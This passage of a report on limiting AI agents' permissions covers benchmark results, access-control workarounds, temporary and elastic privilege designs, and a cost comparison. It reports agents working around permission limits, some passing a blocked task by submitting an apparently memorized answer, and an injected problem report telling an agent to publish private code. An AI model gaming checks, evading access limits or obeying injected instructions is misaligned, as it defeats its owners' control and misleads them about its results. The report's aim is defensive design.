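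Grok 4.5's success rate held up best, but its cost rose by far the most. Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible at the strict level, six because they required changes to protected folders and one because it needed a file from a blocked site. In one pass through the benchmark, Grok 4.5 spent about $48 on these seven tasks at the strict level and just over $1 at the open level, a difference that made up 60% of its extra cost. Telling the agent which limits are final might have saved much of this money, but the researchers didn't test that.

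The results also depend on the agent software. Grok 4.5 lost 7.1 points with Grok Build, its usual software, and 13.9 points with OpenAI's Codex.

For the other 82 tasks, Davidovich and colleagues confirmed that a solution existed within the strict limits. In 50 of them, the benchmark's own solution still worked unchanged, and the agents' success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. In the other 32, that solution no longer worked and a different one was needed. Success on those fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Removing permissions that the usual solution doesn't use therefore had little effect on success. Before putting an agent under a new limit, a company could estimate the effect the same way, by replaying past work under that limit.

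Agents rarely gave up when the policy blocked them. On the 82 solvable tasks, the share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%, while timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4% and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%. So a company that has removed a needed permission may get a late or wrong answer instead of a clear message that something is missing. In 13 runs of the task with the blocked file, agents passed without the data by submitting the expected number, which the models may have memorized.

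Stricter permissions can make even successful runs more expensive. The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna on two tasks, 100 times each at the open and strict levels. On one task, its success rate was 84% at both levels, but the median cost at the strict level was 2.9 times as high. On the other, its success rate fell from 90% to 29% and the median cost tripled. Nearly all of the extra cost came from building workarounds, such as compiling missing tools from source code.

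These figures probably overstate the losses from careful cuts. The researchers applied one policy to every task, so it removed some permissions that tasks needed and left others that they didn't. Many Terminal-Bench tasks also assume administrator rights, which an agent that matches invoices would never use. For two tasks, the benchmark's checks marked correct work as failed because it was in an unexpected folder, which slightly exaggerates the losses.

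### How people get around tight limits

For *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (2009), Bauer, Cranor and colleagues interviewed 13 people who managed access at five organizations, mostly to buildings and rooms. Four of them tried to ban exceptions because they were hard to track. At one organization, the administrator refused to enter any in the system, so the security guards kept their own list of people they could let into certain rooms. At another, people turned up at night without a key or card, and the administrator read them a door code over the phone. He said he had given the code to many maintenance and security staff, though he could change it the next day.

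In both places, the access system no longer showed everyone who could get in. Sinclair and Smith argue in *Preventative Directions For Insider Threat Mitigation Via Access Control* that this is a general pattern in which people with too little access share passwords and copy data, and end up with more access than anyone planned. An oil industry contact told them about a refinery control room whose password was written on the door so that anyone could get in during a fire. They also heard of a head of information security who began each day by working around his own group's policies.

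These are secondhand stories from unnamed colleagues, and they don't show how common workarounds are. Sinclair and Smith acknowledge that solid data is hard to get because people who admit breaking the rules risk getting in trouble. But Sinclair later studied 52 people at four companies and, in *Access Control In and For the Real World* (2013), called current practice "dysfunctional at best".

Agents also look for ways around limits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to try another path after someone denies a request. In Davidovich and colleagues' tests, this mostly led to harmless extra work, because the researchers had checked beforehand that the limits held. Workarounds can be far more dangerous when an agent can reach stray credentials, as at PocketOS, so a company should remove those credentials before it cuts the agent's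 permissions.

### Temporary elevation

Temporary elevation can avoid both workarounds and permanently excessive permissions. Someone normally works with few permissions and gets more for a short time. Sinclair and Smith, for example, remove their own right to change important files, so that they can't damage one by accident, and restore that right when they need to edit. In companies, an administrator may have to ask a manager for the extra access. With "break-glass" access, the employee can take it immediately but has to acknowledge that the company will audit its use.

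Break-glass access suits emergencies, when waiting for approval could be worse than misuse. Bauer and colleagues interviewed a lab manager who allowed only a few people into a room of expensive equipment, but in a fire would have trusted many more to go in and shut the equipment down. He wanted access that worked only in an emergency and alerted him at once when anyone used it.

Audits of employees work partly by deterring misuse. *Managing Information Access in Data-Rich Enterprises with Escalation and Incentives* (Zhao and Johnson, 2010) uses game theory to design a scheme that lets employees take extra access, with audits and incentives that make it in their interest to use that access well. An agent has no career to protect, so an audit can help a company find and repair damage but probably won't discourage the agent from causing it. Agents therefore need limits that software enforces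 while they work.

Granting a permission only when a task calls for it can preserve useful work. Wu and colleagues compared two ways of handling agent skills whose actions exceeded a task's needs. Removing those actions altogether made the skills substantially worse at legitimate tasks. Blocking the actions unless a task authorized and required them preserved all 249 legitimate tasks in the test and cut the number of task sequences with excess privilege from 249 to 27.

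Researchers and vendors disagree about whether an agent should be able to gain permissions during a task. Silverlock's design for Cloudflare never allows it. An agent that needs more permissions has to stop, and someone has to authorize a new task. This is safer if an outsider has misled the agent, because the agent can't persuade anyone to expand its access mid-task. It is also more disruptive when the agent discovers halfway through that it really does need more permissions.

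### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose letting an agent borrow permissions during a task for a price. They argue that any fixed grant large enough for a general-purpose agent will be too large for most of its tasks. They also point out that the planner, the part of an agent that chooses its actions, usually can't see how much authority each option needs.

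Their design has three limits. The baseline is the small set of permissions the agent always has. The envelope is the most the agent may borrow without its owner changing the policy. The ceiling always forbids certain combinations of access. For example, no single session may combine text from outsiders, sensitive data, and a way to send or change things.

The agent pays for borrowed permissions by the minute from a budget that refills over time:

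cost per minute = s × the sum of (h × w) over all borrowed permissions

- **w** is the power of a permission: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration.
- **s** rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination. It is 1.5 when one of the three elements above is present and 3 when two are. The system refuses the third.
- **h** is a surcharge for repeated requests. It starts at 1, rises with each recent request and falls again over time.

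Each permission expires after a set time, and more powerful permissions expire sooner. The agent can save budget by returning permissions early, but if the budget runs out, it loses every permission it has borrowed.

In the paper's example, a coding agent has to repair a failing build in a public project. Its baseline lets it read problem reports from the public, so s is already 1.5.

1. The agent borrows the right to read the code, which costs 1.5 units a minute.
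2. Six minutes later, it has found the fault and borrows the right to change the code. Because it can now publish changes, s rises to 3. The two permissions have a combined power of 4, so the cost is 12 units a minute, or about 14 with the surcharge.
3. After another six minutes, it returns both permissions. The total is 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units.

Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240 units and left the agent able to change the code for more than three times as long.

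In a second example, an attacker uses a problem report to instruct the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to eight private projects but doesn't have enough budget left for a ninth, and the owner then receives a single request covering 22 more. The ceiling blocks publication throughout, even after the agent has lost access to the private code, because the agent may retain what it read.

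The budget also firmly limits borrowed authority. In the example, it starts at 600 units and refills at 5 a minute, so the agent can spend at most 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 units in an hour unless the owner approves more. Even if each write permission uses the fewest units possible, 900 units cover at most five. But an agent can copy a file in seconds, so Parkinson and colleagues recommend that the ceiling or a separate approval cover any action nobody can undo.

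The proposal has no experimental results, only examples from a short simulation with numbers chosen to show how the design behaves. The nearest evidence is the experiment on privilege labels by Parkinson and colleagues. Given labels and an instruction to prefer less privilege, seven of eight models completed more scenarios without a powerful tool. In the best case, the share rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. Those labels were fixed and cost the agent nothing, so it isn't known how agents would handle prices that change as they work.

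The surcharge could penalize honest agents. In Davidovich and colleagues' tests, runs that met a blocked network address averaged 10.5 refusals each, partly because ordinary software retries automatically. At the example's settings, if an agent made ten permission requests in quick succession, the next would cost about 3.5 times the normal price.

The ceiling could be an even bigger problem for the invoice agent. If the manufacturer counts its orders as sensitive, the agent's ordinary job involves all three elements that the ceiling forbids combining: suppliers' messages, orders and payment drafts. The manufacturer would then have to approve an exception or split the job between two agents, one that extracts the figures from each invoice and another that compares them with the order without ever seeing the supplier's text.

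Parkinson and colleagues also suggest that a permission the agent borrows repeatedly could become part of its baseline, if the owner agrees. They say repeated use shows a need but not that permanent access is safe. Repeated approvals may not even show a need, since *Let the Agent Do It?* found that they can reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver. Silverlock adds that an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine.

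### A break-even calculation

A company can compare keeping a permission, removing it and granting it temporarily by estimating what each would cost in a year. Suppose the manufacturer is deciding whether its invoice agent should be able to correct purchase orders. This would help when an order contains a typing error, but the agent could also make an order match a false invoice. All of the numbers here are invented:

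| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance per year that the agent causes a serious loss with this permission (p) | 2% |
| Size of the loss (L) | $100,000 |
| Cost when the agent needs the permission and lacks it, mostly a clerk's time (c) | $50 |
| Cost of approving one temporary grant (a) | $10 |
| Yearly cost of running the system for temporary grants (f) | $300 |
| Share of the risk that remains with temporary grants (r) | 10% |

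If n is the number of invoices per year that need the permission, the yearly costs are:

- Keep it: p × L = $2,000
- Remove it: n × c = $50n
- Grant it temporarily: f + n × a + r × p × L = $500 + $10n

| Invoices per year that need it | Keep | Remove | Grant temporarily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,000 | **$0** | $500 |
| 12 | $2,000 | **$600** | $620 |
| 60 | $2,000 | $3,000 | **$1,100** |
| 300 | **$2,000** | $15,000 | $3,500 |
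| 1, but a delay would cost $10,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 | **$510** |

If the only options were keeping or removing the permission, the break-even point would be 40 invoices a year. If temporary grants are also available, removal is cheapest up to 12 invoices, a temporary grant from 13 to 149, and permanent access above 150.

The last row shows how a rare need can change the answer. If the agent needs the permission only once a year, when an error in an order holds up payment for a part the factory can't run without, removing the permission would cost five times as much as keeping it. Usage logs could easily miss that one use. A temporary grant costs far less than either, provided that someone is available to approve it in time.

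The case for temporary grants depends on approvers checking requests carefully. In Yan's study, people who wrote rules let through 60% of unwanted actions. If approvers let through the same share of harmful requests, r might be closer to 60% than 10%. A temporary grant would then cost $1,500 + $10n and be the cheapest option only for between 38 and 49 invoices a year. Sending people more requests could therefore cancel much of the benefit, even if each one takes only a minute.

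The chance of a serious loss is the hardest number to estimate, but a company can calculate how high it must be to justify removing a permission. If removal affects 12 invoices a year and costs $600, it pays off when the chance of a $100,000 loss that year is above 0.6%. A manager may find it easier to judge whether the risk is above that threshold than to estimate it exactly. The loss estimate should cover everything the permission lets the agent do, so for permission to start build jobs, it must include the 25 operations the agent can reach through those jobs.
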